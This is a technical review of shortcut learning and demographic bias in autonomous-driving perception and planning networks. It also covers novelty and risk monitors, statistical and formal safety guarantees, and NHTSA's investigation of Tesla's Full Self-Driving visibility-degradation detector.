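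Tang and colleagues argue that resampling can't solve this problem because it doesn't change how the car's speed feeds into the plan. Their network makes one plan from scene features that exclude the car's motion and another from features that include it, then combines the two. Their argument may be a little too strong. About a quarter of nuScenes isn't simple straight driving, and giving more weight to frames where the driver brakes or turns unexpectedly would penalize a planner more for relying on speed. This would help less with a dataset that has few such frames.

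### Shortcuts in routes and demonstrations

Some shortcuts work in every recording. Many CARLA controllers receive target points, which mark the route along the centre of the lane about every 30 metres. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) trained one controller with target points and another with commands such as "turn right". The controller with target points completed 84% of its route on average, and the one with commands completed 56%.

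To find out why, they forced the car out of its lane. The planned path then led straight to the nearest target point. The controller had learned to head for these points because the driver in the recordings always passes through them. Heading for them brings a drifting car back to the lane centre, but if the next point lies beyond a bend, the car cuts the corner and can enter the oncoming lane.

Reweighting would probably do little here, since no recording shows a driver missing a target point. Jaeger and colleagues instead changed the network, which had been averaging its features over the whole area around the car and so discarding their positions. Keeping the positions raised route completion from 84% to 93% and cut collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding shifted and rotated camera views to the training data cut these collisions further, to 0.10 per kilometre.

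They also found a bias that made the car safer. The recorded driver used only four target speeds, but the controller also used speeds in between. When the model was uncertain whether a light would turn red, it predicted an intermediate speed, which slowed the car down. A new version that always chose the most likely of the four speeds had 1.25 collisions with vehicles per kilometre, compared with 0.70 before. Using an average of the four speeds, weighted by their probabilities, reduced this to 0.83. Removing a bias can therefore make driving worse, and only a closed-loop test would reveal this.

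The demonstrations themselves can be at fault. Zimmerlin and colleagues trained controllers on drives by a program that had access to every pedestrian's position, so it braked for people still hidden behind parked vehicles. The camera images given to the controllers didn't show the reason for braking. The team changed the program to brake later and harder, once the pedestrian was in view. Controllers trained on the new drives hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, although the program's own collision rate hadn't changed. Giving the original braking frames more weight might have made matters worse by teaching the controller to brake for parked vehicles in general.

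Planners can also pick up irrelevant details of the scenery. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* describes a planner that often attended to distant or hidden areas with no bearing on its path, perhaps because it had memorised landmarks. Masking the far left and right of its bird's-eye view, without retraining, raised its success rate on Bench2Drive from 36% to 41%. Retraining with the edges masked and the rest compressed into coarser patches raised it to 57%. The open-loop error fell only from 1.45 to 1.43 metres, so an open-loop test would have missed nearly all of this improvement.

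### Removing one road user at a time

In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a way to look for such shortcuts in a finished planner. They applied it to SparseDrive, which stores a list of features for each road user it detects. The audit sets one road user's features to zero, reruns only the planning part and measures how far the plan moves. Dividing that distance by the largest such distance in the frame gives the road user's influence, I.

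Influence alone doesn't reveal a shortcut, because a planner should respond strongly to a car braking ahead. The audit therefore also calculates a physical relevance score ρ between 0 and 1. It is high for a road user in the car's path or on course to collide with it, and near 0 for one well off to the side. The reliance score is

R = I × (1 − ρ)

The full formula has another factor for how much influence varies between environments, which a single-frame test can't measure. The audit flags a road user if R exceeds 0.5 and ρ is below 0.6. For example, it flags an object beside the road with I = 0.9 and ρ = 0.05, which scores R = 0.86, but not a car ahead with I = 1 and ρ = 0.8.

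In 81 nuScenes frames with 4,016 detected road users, removing a relevant road user moved SparseDrive's plan by an average of 0.046 relative to the plan's size, while removing an irrelevant one moved it by 0.005. SparseDrive therefore responds mostly to relevant road users. But removing the most influential irrelevant road user in each frame moved the plan by an average of 0.048, about as much as removing an average relevant one. Guo and colleagues regard this as evidence of occasional severe shortcuts.

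That comparison is between a maximum and an average. Each frame has about 50 detected road users, most of them irrelevant, and the largest of so many values will be far above their mean even if the differences are mostly noise. Comparing the maximum with the value for the most influential relevant road user in the same frame would be fairer.

The team then removed all flagged road users, 1.6 per frame on average. SparseDrive's open-loop error rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and its collision rate from zero to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues conclude that open-loop error can't detect a change in what a planner relies on. The increases could instead mean that the removal made the plans slightly worse. A parked car outside the lane may help show where the road runs, and a feature list full of zeros may be unlike anything in training. Closed-loop tests could help settle this, but the team leaves them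 to future work.

Real recordings have no ground-truth labels for relevance, so the team also built 400 artificial scenes. They gave a simple scripted planner two deliberate shortcuts, braking for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards only in sunshine. The audit found the shortcuts with 95% precision and 89% recall. Flagging by influence alone had a precision of 34%, because it also flagged real hazards. The scripted planner defined hazards by position and time to collision, much as ρ does, which probably made the test easier than it would be with a real planner.

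### Resampling faces

Face detection provides the most direct evidence that latent resampling can narrow a gap between groups of people. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure* (2019), Amini, Soleimany and colleagues trained a VAE to detect faces in images, using 200,000 celebrity photographs and 200,000 images without faces. They applied the resampling rule from the 2018 driving controller to the faces. The ten faces with the highest weights showed features such as headwear, shadows, tilted heads and darker skin. The researchers used no labels for skin tone or gender in training.

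The test set contained photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries, labeled as darker or lighter and as male or female. The team calculated accuracy for each of the four groups and used the variance of these accuracies to measure bias.

| Resampling | Mean accuracy | Variance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 28.8 |
| α = 0.1 | 95.8% | 25.4 |
| α = 0.01 | 97.1% | 9.5 |
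| α = 0.001 | 97.4% | 9.4 |

A smaller α gives rare faces a larger boost. The standard deviation across groups fell from about 5.4 to 3.1 percentage points. The version without resampling was an ordinary classifier without a decoder, so the VAE could explain part of the difference. But the steady improvement as α fell suggests that resampling caused most of it.

Accuracy rose clearly for darker-skinned men and hardly changed for lighter-skinned men, who had the highest accuracy throughout. Amini and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the small number of darker-skinned men in the training photographs, which resampling can't increase.

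Variance is an incomplete measure of fairness because it also falls if results worsen for the group with the highest accuracy. The test contained only photographs with faces, so a network that always reported a face would have scored 100% for every group. This extreme is unlikely because the team tracked accuracy on validation images that included non-faces, but some of the gain could still come from the network becoming slightly more likely to report faces.

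### Which pedestrians detectors miss

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors, which draw boxes around people in street images. These are perception models that, unlike end-to-end controllers, don't steer or brake. The team labelled gender and age by appearance in 8,311 images and used existing skin-tone labels for one of the datasets. They counted a person as missed if none of a detector's boxes overlapped the correct one by more than 50%. The table shows the average miss rates of the eight detectors.

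| Group | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Age made by far the largest difference. Over all images, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap persisted in better detectors. Faster R-CNN, one of the two most accurate, missed 26% of children and 5% of adults.

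Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they look smaller in the image. This is plausible, but they didn't compare children with adults of the same apparent height. When they removed adults at random from the test set, they found the same gap, which rules out the balance of the test set as the cause. This test doesn't show whether adding children to the training data would help. If size is the main cause, sharper images might help more than reweighting.

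The detectors missed men and women equally often by day, but at night they missed women 3.4 percentage points more often than men. The nighttime difference was statistically significant for six of the eight detectors.

The average skin-tone gap over all images was only 0.4 points, but that average combines detectors with gaps in opposite directions. Three general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points. Three of the four pedestrian-specific detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points, but none of these differences was significant. All the skin-tone results come from one American dataset with 789 darker-skinned pedestrians. The miss rates at night are consistent with a group of only 119, so the night results are too uncertain to rule out a moderate gap in either direction.

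Small groups also explain why the age gap was no longer significant in rain for three of the pedestrian-specific detectors. Li and colleagues describe this as a slight improvement in fairness, but the average gap was about 21 points in both wet and dry conditions. Every miss rate for children in the rain is a multiple of 5%, so there were probably only 20 of them.

### From detectors to controllers

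A difference in detection rates between groups of pedestrians doesn't necessarily produce an equal difference in collision rates. A car's camera captures a pedestrian in many successive images, so the car may miss a child in one and still brake in time. An end-to-end controller may also respond to a person without outputting a bounding box, or detect a person internally and fail to respond.

The planner studies by Codevilla, Zimmerlin, Guo and their colleagues don't break down results by pedestrians' age, gender or skin tone. Codevilla and colleagues did note that their controller reacted better to common car models and colours, and that this raises ethical questions. They gave no figures for the gap, and it is weak evidence of how a controller would treat different people.

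Researchers could test for bias directly in a simulator by running the same route twice with the same traffic, once with an adult stepping into the road and once with a child, and comparing how early the car brakes and how often it hits the pedestrian. Repeating the pairs in daylight and darkness would show whether the gaps found in detectors also affect driving. Making the adult and the child equally tall in some pairs would help separate the effect of size from that of appearance.

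## Turning a detector into a safety argument

An alarm makes a car safer only if it comes early enough and the car's response, called the fallback, is safer than driving on. The fallback could be braking, switching to another planner or warning the driver, as in the Tesla system described in the next section. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions. It therefore has to cover the fallback as well as the detector.

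### Crashes prevented and crashes caused

A rough balance for one hour of driving looks like this:

crashes prevented = λ × r × q × s

crashes caused = f × h

Here λ is the number of failures per hour that would end in a crash, r is the monitor's recall, q is the share of alarms that leave enough time, and s is the chance that the fallback then prevents the crash. f is the number of false alarms per hour, and h is the chance that a needless fallback causes a crash.

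Take a controller that fails once in 1,000 hours and a monitor with 95% recall and one false alarm an hour. In 1,000 hours, it raises 0.95 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about one alarm in a thousand is real. If 80% of correct alarms come in time and the fallback then works in 90% of cases, the monitor prevents 0.00068 crashes an hour. It does more harm than good if more than about one needless fallback in 1,460 causes a crash. (This counts all crashes equally, although a bump from behind is usually less serious than hitting a pedestrian.)

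The time an alarm must leave depends on speed. With a delay t before braking starts, a car at speed v that slows at a rate a needs a distance of

d = v t + v² / (2a)

At 50 km/h and 6 m/s², braking takes about 16 metres, and each second of delay adds 14.

### From flagged frames to alarms

The threshold in the 2018 VAE detector flags 5% of normal frames, which would be 5,400 frames an hour at 30 frames per second. Flagged frames often come in runs, because a shadow or a road sign stays in view for a while. Counting each unbroken run as one alarm lowers the number of alarms, and ignoring short runs lowers it further.

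The table shows false alarms for two simplified cameras that both flag 5% of frames. In one, each frame is flagged independently. In the other, a flagged frame is followed by another flagged frame 90% of the time, so the average run lasts ten frames.

| Flagged frames in a row | Delay | Independent frames | Clustered frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 s | 5,130 an hour | 540 an hour |
| 5 | 0.17 s | 1 in 31 hours | 354 an hour |
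| 30 | 1 s | practically none | 25 an hour |
| 90 | 3 s | practically none | 1 in 22 hours |

Wrongly assuming that frames are independent makes persistence look far more effective than it is. With clustered frames, reaching a rate of one false alarm in 22 hours delays each alarm by three seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres. Even then, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and some of those would come too late because of the delay. Real clusters can also last much longer than in this example. A long tunnel or an hour of snow would last long enough to pass any practical persistence test.

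### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold without assuming a shape for the scores, unlike the Gamma curve in SelfOracle. The engineer sets aside n normal examples that played no part in training and computes their novelty scores α₁ to αₙ. A new example with score α then gets the p-value

p = ( 1 + number of i with αᵢ ≥ α ) / ( n + 1 )

The alarm goes off if p is at most ε. The limit on false alarms requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the new example and the n calibration examples is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so the probability of a false alarm is at most ε.

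The guarantee limits false alarms but not misses, and it holds for any score, even a useless one. At ε = 0.05, a score drawn at random would have a 5% false-alarm rate but catch only 5% of unfamiliar scenes.

Successive video frames aren't exchangeable, because each one closely resembles the one before. A false-alarm rate of 5% could mean no alarms on 19 drives and constant alarms on the twentieth. Similarly, 2,000 calibration frames from three sunny drives amount to little more than three examples.

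One solution is to calibrate on whole drives, giving each drive the highest score among its frames. The bound then applies to a drive, but calibration needs a lot of data. To limit false alarms to one in 1,000 one-hour drives, an engineer would need at least 999 calibration drives, because the smallest possible p-value with n calibration drives is 1/(n + 1). Future drives would also have to be exchangeable with the calibration drives, and drives in a new city or season might not be.

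### Combining p-values over time

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, combined conformal p-values with a VAE. For each camera image, the VAE draws several sets of latent values (ten, for example) and decodes each set into a reconstruction, whose squared error gives a p-value. The detector combines these p-values into M and adds up log M over time. Ramakrishna and colleagues' detector later did the same with p-values from 20 successive frames.

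Their p-value formula omits the 1 normally added to both the numerator and the denominator, so p can be zero, which makes M infinite. The omission also weakens the guarantee. With their 2,040 calibration images, an exchangeable normal frame has a 1 in 2,041 chance of scoring above all of them. At 30 frames per second, about 53 normal frames an hour would get a p-value of zero and fail even the strictest threshold.

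Cai and Koutsoukos treat the ten p-values as independent, but all ten come from one image. If a normal frame contains a road sign that the VAE reconstructs poorly, all ten p-values may be around 0.05. M is then about 2,100, even though one normal frame in twenty is at least as strange. In one of their normal test runs, the score rose at a speed-limit sign but stayed below the alarm threshold.

The detector was tested on an emergency braking system in the CARLA simulator. A network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a controller used this estimate to brake from speeds of between 90 and 100 km/h. Rain affected the images but not the grip of the tyres. In 92 of 200 runs, the rain became heavier than in training, and in one of these the distance error reached almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

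With ten samples per image, one setting of the detector caught all 92 runs with an average delay of 18.65 frames, just under a second. It raised no false alarms in the other 108 runs. If those runs lasted about seven seconds each, like the one the paper describes in detail, they total only 13 minutes of driving, and zero false alarms in that time is statistically compatible with a rate of up to 14 an hour. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the alarm threshold by searching for short delays, so the conformal bound on single frames doesn't apply to the final alarm. They stopped each run at the alarm, so the test can't show whether a fallback would have prevented the crash.

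A second test used black lines painted on the road to mislead an end-to-end controller. The detector flagged all 105 attacks, of which 69 caused a crash. The other 36 alarms were correct, because the road was unfamiliar, but the car would not have needed a fallback.

The team also tried a faster detector that maps each image to a point and measures the point's distance from the centre of the training data. It took about 2 milliseconds per image, compared with 37 for the VAE with ten samples. It combines p-values from successive frames, but Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that these aren't guaranteed to be independent. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) cites conformal detectors from 2023 and 2024 that address this problem and are designed for time series and dependent data.

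### Guarantees based on performance

Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, ignore how unusual the input looks and measure how well the robot performs. Their training method produces a controller together with an upper bound C̄ on its average cost in environments like those in training. Cost runs from 0 to 1, where 1 could mean a failed attempt. After n attempts in new environments with an average cost of C, the detector declares a harmful change if

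C > C̄ + √( ln(1/δ′) / (2n) )

The square root accounts for chance variation in a small sample. If the bound C̄ is wrong with probability at most δ, the false-alarm probability is at most δ + δ′. A matching test can declare the new environments no harder than the old ones, also with a bounded probability of error. If neither test reaches a conclusion, the result is "unknown".

In one experiment, a robot arm learned to pick up mugs. Its failure bound was 0.1, with δ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.04. To raise an alarm, the formula then requires at least six failures in ten attempts, or three in three. When the team tested a real arm on bowls instead of mugs, the detector raised the alarm after three attempts.

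The method rarely flags harmless changes. When a simulated drone course had a different arrangement of obstacles but the drone's average performance was almost the same as in training, the method flagged 0.1% of test sets, while two detectors based on the network's confidence flagged 100% and 98.6%. In tests with a real drone, it also detected strong wind, which the drone's depth images can't show.

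The detector is hard to use for cars because it relies on failures that have already happened. Suppose the bound is one crash in 1,000 hour-long drives and the true rate in a new city is one in 100. With δ′ = 0.04, the average cost would typically pass the threshold only after about 20,000 drives and 200 crashes. Detection would be much faster with a cost based on near misses, like the drone's cost, which rose as the drone got closer to an obstacle. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs in future work, which would avoid waiting for failures but would make the result depend on the predictions. Their guarantee also assumes that test environments are independent, but the successive stretches of road a car drives on are not.

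### Proofs over generated images

Statistical guarantees allow some errors, whereas formal verification tries to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a set. Camera images make this hard because even a small one has thousands of pixels. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore search the latent space of a VAE. They join its decoder D to the controller F to make one network,

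H(z) = F( D(z) )

which turns eight latent variables into a steering command. The original images had 5,120 grey pixels.

They group the training images by steering action, for example all right turns, and take the latent codes within two standard deviations of the group's average. The set to check is the smallest convex shape around these codes, slightly enlarged. A verification program then calculates bounds on H's output over the entire shape.

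A network with one latent variable shows the principle. Suppose z lies between −1 and 2, the decoder computes 2z + 1 and replaces negative results with 0, and the controller multiplies the decoder's output by 0.1 and adds 0.05. The decoder's output then lies between 0 and 5, so the steering command lies between 0.05 and 0.55. If positive commands mean right, this proves that the controller steers right for all of the infinitely many values of z in that range.

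Parameshwaran and Wang checked two controllers on images from a simulated track. Both met all five requirements on clean images. After the team retrained the VAE on images with 80% to 120% of normal brightness, the smaller controller failed one requirement on how sharply it steered. The larger one met all five up to a range of 60% to 140%, but at 50% to 150% it failed even the requirement to steer in the right direction. Nearly all the checks took less than a second, while checks on the pixels took three to five seconds.

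These proofs cover only pictures that the decoder can produce from the chosen shape. To extend them to real images, Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the controller gives nearly the same output for an image and its reconstruction, with a target difference of about 1%. They can measure this difference on recorded images but can't prove that it stays small for others. If the VAE's training data contained no pedestrians, the decoder may be unable to produce a picture of one from any latent code. The chosen shape also leaves out the most unusual training images, since it includes only codes near each group's average.

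The requirements are weak. Steering very slightly right in a sharp right-hand bend would satisfy the direction requirement. In one formula, the paper groups images by the controller's own output instead of the recorded action, so a controller that swapped left and right could still pass. Each proof covers a single image, so it can't show that the car stays in its lane.

A novelty detector could help by checking whether a new image is close to those the proof covers. The safety argument would then depend on the detector catching images that are not, and there is no proof that it will.

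### What safety standards ask for

The established standard for electronics in cars, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example because a camera network doesn't recognise a person. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarises the ISO 21448 process, based on the draft available at the time. Developers identify conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, test the system in known dangerous scenarios, and then search for unknown ones, adding each one they find to the known list. At the end, they estimate how likely the remaining unknown scenarios are and either accept the risk or change the system. The process excludes deliberate attacks, so the painted lines in the experiment above would need a separate safety argument.

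ISO published the finished standard later in 2022. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including its training and test data. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, specifies the fallback for automated lane keeping. The car must recognise when it can't continue, ask the driver to take over, and perform a manoeuvre that minimises risk if the driver doesn't respond.

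Borg and colleagues point out that standards such as ISO 21448 let developers decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. They used AMLAS, a method from the University of York that lists 34 pieces of evidence. AMLAS requires developers to explain why their data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For completeness, for example, the team required the data to include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres.

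### An autoencoder in a safety case

SMIRK, the subject of their safety case, is an emergency braking system for a simulated car. It shows what can happen when a novelty detector becomes part of a safety argument, although it isn't an end-to-end controller. Its conditions are deliberately simple: an empty country road in clear daylight, a speed of up to 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian.

When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, SMIRK uses a neural network to check the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the image is unfamiliar. If it is, SMIRK does not brake. The team chose this because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses but cannot counteract sudden braking for no reason.

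The table shows the effect of the autoencoder on the final test images, for distances up to 80 metres. A false detection is a box that overlaps a real pedestrian by less than half or contains no pedestrian.

| | Without autoencoder | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| False detections | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |
| Five-image sequences with at least two misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

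SMIRK met its limit of one false detection per 1,000 images only with the autoencoder. Adding it raised the miss rate within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the 7% allowed in the safety case.

All 2,762 additional misses involved pedestrians less than 50 metres away, and 2,546 involved the only man in these test images, a construction worker. The miss rate for him rose from 0.08% to 3.8%, while the rate for the one woman in the test hardly changed. The training images contained two other men, one in casual and one in business clothes. The autoencoder presumably treated the construction worker's appearance as unfamiliar, and the system did not brake for people it flagged as unfamiliar.

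The limit for repeated misses is also inconsistent. The original requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of five-image sequences, but the results section uses a limit of 3%. SMIRK's rate of 2.3% meets only the looser limit.

In simulator tests, the whole system braked in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. The system never braked for the 13 spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids that served as unfamiliar objects. These shapes are a limited test of novelty, since unfamiliar objects on a real road could include an animal, a wheelchair or a person in an unusual costume. The safety argument also relies on an attentive driver, because not braking when an image looks strange would be much harder to justify in a driverless car.

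### Triggering the fallback by novelty or risk

A monitor can check whether the planned path looks dangerous instead of whether the scene is unfamiliar. Janssen, Braat and colleagues argue for this in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), because a driving network may handle some unfamiliar scenes and fail in familiar ones. In their design, TransFuser++ drives until the predicted risk becomes too high. Then a second planner takes over and searches for the path of lowest risk.

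The monitor adds up the risks from nearby road users, lane markings, junctions and the edge of the road at each point on the planned path. The risk from a road user is highest at its predicted position and falls with distance along a bell curve. Traffic rules change these risks. For example, if an ambulance is less than 20 metres from a junction or about to reach it, the car loses its right of way and the junction's risk value rises from 0 to 4. The second planner takes over if the highest risk along the path exceeds 0.7.

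Janssen and colleagues tested 160 variations of a car or ambulance running a red light in CARLA. TransFuser++ alone hit the other vehicle in 48 runs. Adding the monitor and the second planner cut this to 5, a reduction of about 89%. But in 7 runs the car hit trees or fences, which never happened with TransFuser++ alone, because the second planner's path away from the other vehicle was too sharp for the car to follow. Counting both kinds of collision, the car crashed in as many as 12 runs, a reduction of about 75%.

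Without any fallback, a newer driving model, TFv6, had eight collisions with vehicles and none with trees or fences. In this test, improving the main controller worked at least as well as adding a second planner. The fallback also had unrealistic advantages. The simulator supplied the true speeds of other vehicles, the lane layout and the identity of ambulances, and the program ran slower than real time. Every run contained a dangerous vehicle, so the test gives no estimate of how often the second planner would take over needlessly on an ordinary drive.

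In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) compared several triggers on the same driving model, Alpamayo 1.5. They ran the model in scenes rebuilt from real drives, and people labelled its plans safe or unsafe. The novelty monitors were SelfOracle's two autoencoders, retrained on about 126,000 images from other scenes. A simple risk rule raised an alarm if another road user was in the area the car could reach within two seconds.

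The third type of monitor used the explanation that Alpamayo writes for each plan. A language model used the path's position relative to the lane to check whether the path carried out the manoeuvre in the explanation. Yu and colleagues tried four language models. The table shows alarms for 100 plans, 9 of them unsafe, and for a separate set of 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes.

| Monitor | Unsafe plans caught (of 9) | False alarms (of 91) | Hazardous set (of 15) |
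|---|---|---|---|
| Simple autoencoder | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Two-second rule | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| Path against explanation | 7 | 18 to 38 | 7 to 10 |

The two-second rule caught one more of the nine unsafe plans than the simple autoencoder but raised twice as many false alarms, which is no real evidence that this kind of risk trigger is better. Comparing the path with the explanation worked best, but even in its most precise version, only 28% of alarms were correct. The test was also made easier because people had already removed a third of the original 150 plans, leaving 100, because their explanations were unreliable. Most of those explanations contained claims that the images didn't support. A car would need to screen out such explanations automatically.

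RiskMonitor gives stronger support for using predicted risk, because braking on its predictions more than halved collisions in simulation. But it often missed collisions with objects that the planner had not detected. The risk monitor of Janssen and colleagues has the same weakness, because it gets its objects from TransFuser++'s detections. An image-based novelty detector might flag such an object if the object changes the image enough.

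The two triggers could therefore set off different responses. High predicted risk might justify hard braking, while novelty alone might only make the car slow down a little, as Pomerleau's van and Richter and Roy's robot car did. A mild response makes false alarms less dangerous. If one in 100,000 needless slowdowns caused a crash, the car in the first example could have up to 68 false alarms an hour before they outweighed the benefit. That assumes slowing down prevents as many crashes as the original fallback, which is optimistic for a hazard only a few metres ahead.

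## Unfamiliar conditions in cars on public roads

Some cars already have a monitor meant to warn the driver when the driving software cannot handle the conditions. Carmakers publish little about these monitors, so outsiders learn about them mainly from crash investigations. In one such investigation, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is examining Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a person supervises. FSD relies on cameras alone, and NHTSA is investigating whether its "degradation detection" system warns the driver in time when glare, fog or dust obscures the cameras' view.

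### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla introduced the detector in 2021, when the company began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras only. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day.

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024. Its opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes and estimates that 2,410,002 vehicles had FSD. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002) covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes. One of the nine was fatal and another injured someone. According to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, an upgrade means the agency has enough information to suspect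 a real and significant safety problem. NHTSA can still close the case without finding a defect, or it can force a recall.

In 2024, the alleged defect was a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. In 2026, it also narrowed to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver, so the investigation now concerns a failure monitor rather than FSD's driving in general.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that opened the new phase, reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the detector either missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes with the same pattern, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. An alert immediately before a crash would have counted as a miss in the simulator tests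 of SelfOracle.

A monitor that uses the same cameras as the controller can lose information when the controller does. Complete whiteout should be easy to recognise, but thin dust might hide a distant car while leaving nearby lane markings clear. Most of the image would then look normal, so a score averaged over the whole frame, like the 2018 VAE detector's, could stay low.

Tesla told NHTSA that its update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it, and by Tesla's own analysis the update would not have changed the other six. NHTSA is concerned about both the original detector and the updated one. When it upgraded the case, the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

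### How many crashes there were

The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The agency is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

The Office of Senator Markey argues in a letter that Tesla's crash data may undercount some of the most serious incidents, because in several fatal crashes the company reportedly received no data from the car. Hill and Parkinson reported further deaths in crashes where FSD or Tesla's older Autopilot system was said to be engaged (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, November 2026). Redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about these crashes, and nothing so far ties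 them to poor visibility.

### The questions of July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. The letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), gives the best public clues to how the detector works. It names two versions or components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, NHTSA asks how much data Tesla used for training and testing, how many of those examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust, and what threshold Tesla set. The agency also asks for ten random examples of every condition that triggers the failsafe.

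NHTSA's questions suggest that Tesla uses a classifier trained on labelled examples of bad visibility, though Tesla has not published its method. Most of the detectors in earlier sections instead learn what normal driving looks like and flag anything else. A classifier can be more accurate than those detectors on the conditions in its training set, but it isn't trained to detect conditions that nobody labelled.

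NHTSA also asked for the counts of true and false positives and negatives, which would give the detector's precision and recall on Tesla's test data. In other requests, it asked how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and FSD switching itself off. Even with an accurate detector, delays in recognition and alerting leave the driver less time to react. If a dust cloud comes into view six seconds before a collision, and the system takes three seconds to recognise it and one more to alert the driver, the driver has two seconds left.

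NHTSA has also asked Tesla why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers' reactions. Tesla may have made the change because drivers found frequent alerts annoying. NHTSA also asked what Tesla did to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking they caused, and whether those changes made the detector miss more cases of poor visibility. Raising a detection threshold usually has that effect, but the public documents don't show whether Tesla raised one.

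The agency also asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Its contents are not public, and the title alone is poor evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. In a *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA gave the company until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests, including those about individual crashes, "Radar Saves Us" and false detections. The August deadline still applied to the questions about the detector's logic, training data and error counts. As of early December 2026, the investigation still appears to be open, with no published defect finding and no recall.

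### Tesla's side

Tesla argues that it has largely solved the problem of glare. On an April 2025 earnings call, transcribed in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, an analyst asked how a camera-only car would handle sun glare, fog and dust. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, answered that glare doesn't blind the camera. Normally, an image signal processor turns the sensor's light measurements into a picture, and this step washes out the picture when the camera faces the sun. Musk said FSD skips the step and uses the measurements directly, an approach he called "direct photon count". He added that the car can drive almost straight at the sun and probably sees slightly better in fog than the average person.

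Skipping the processor can preserve detail that processing would discard, so it should help more with glare than with thick fog or dust, which keep light from reaching the sensor. A detector threshold set on processed pictures may be wrong for raw measurements. NHTSA asked whether Tesla had adjusted its thresholds for this reason, and whether the new approach would have helped in each of the crashes.

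Tesla also points out that the driver remains responsible. Its owner's manual, in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, warns that rain, snow, direct sun and fog can significantly degrade performance, and that the driver must be ready to take over at any time. But NHTSA's letter quotes public posts in which Tesla said that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and can react safely to strange scenarios "no matter how rare". The agency asked Tesla whether these and 13 other statements are accurate. It suspects that the nine drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle.

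Tesla's main safety evidence is its collision rate. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), cars with FSD engaged travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles per major collision, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features on. The cars people drove themselves therefore had about 2.4 to 2.7 times as many major collisions per mile, although the two groups may have driven on different roads and in different weather.

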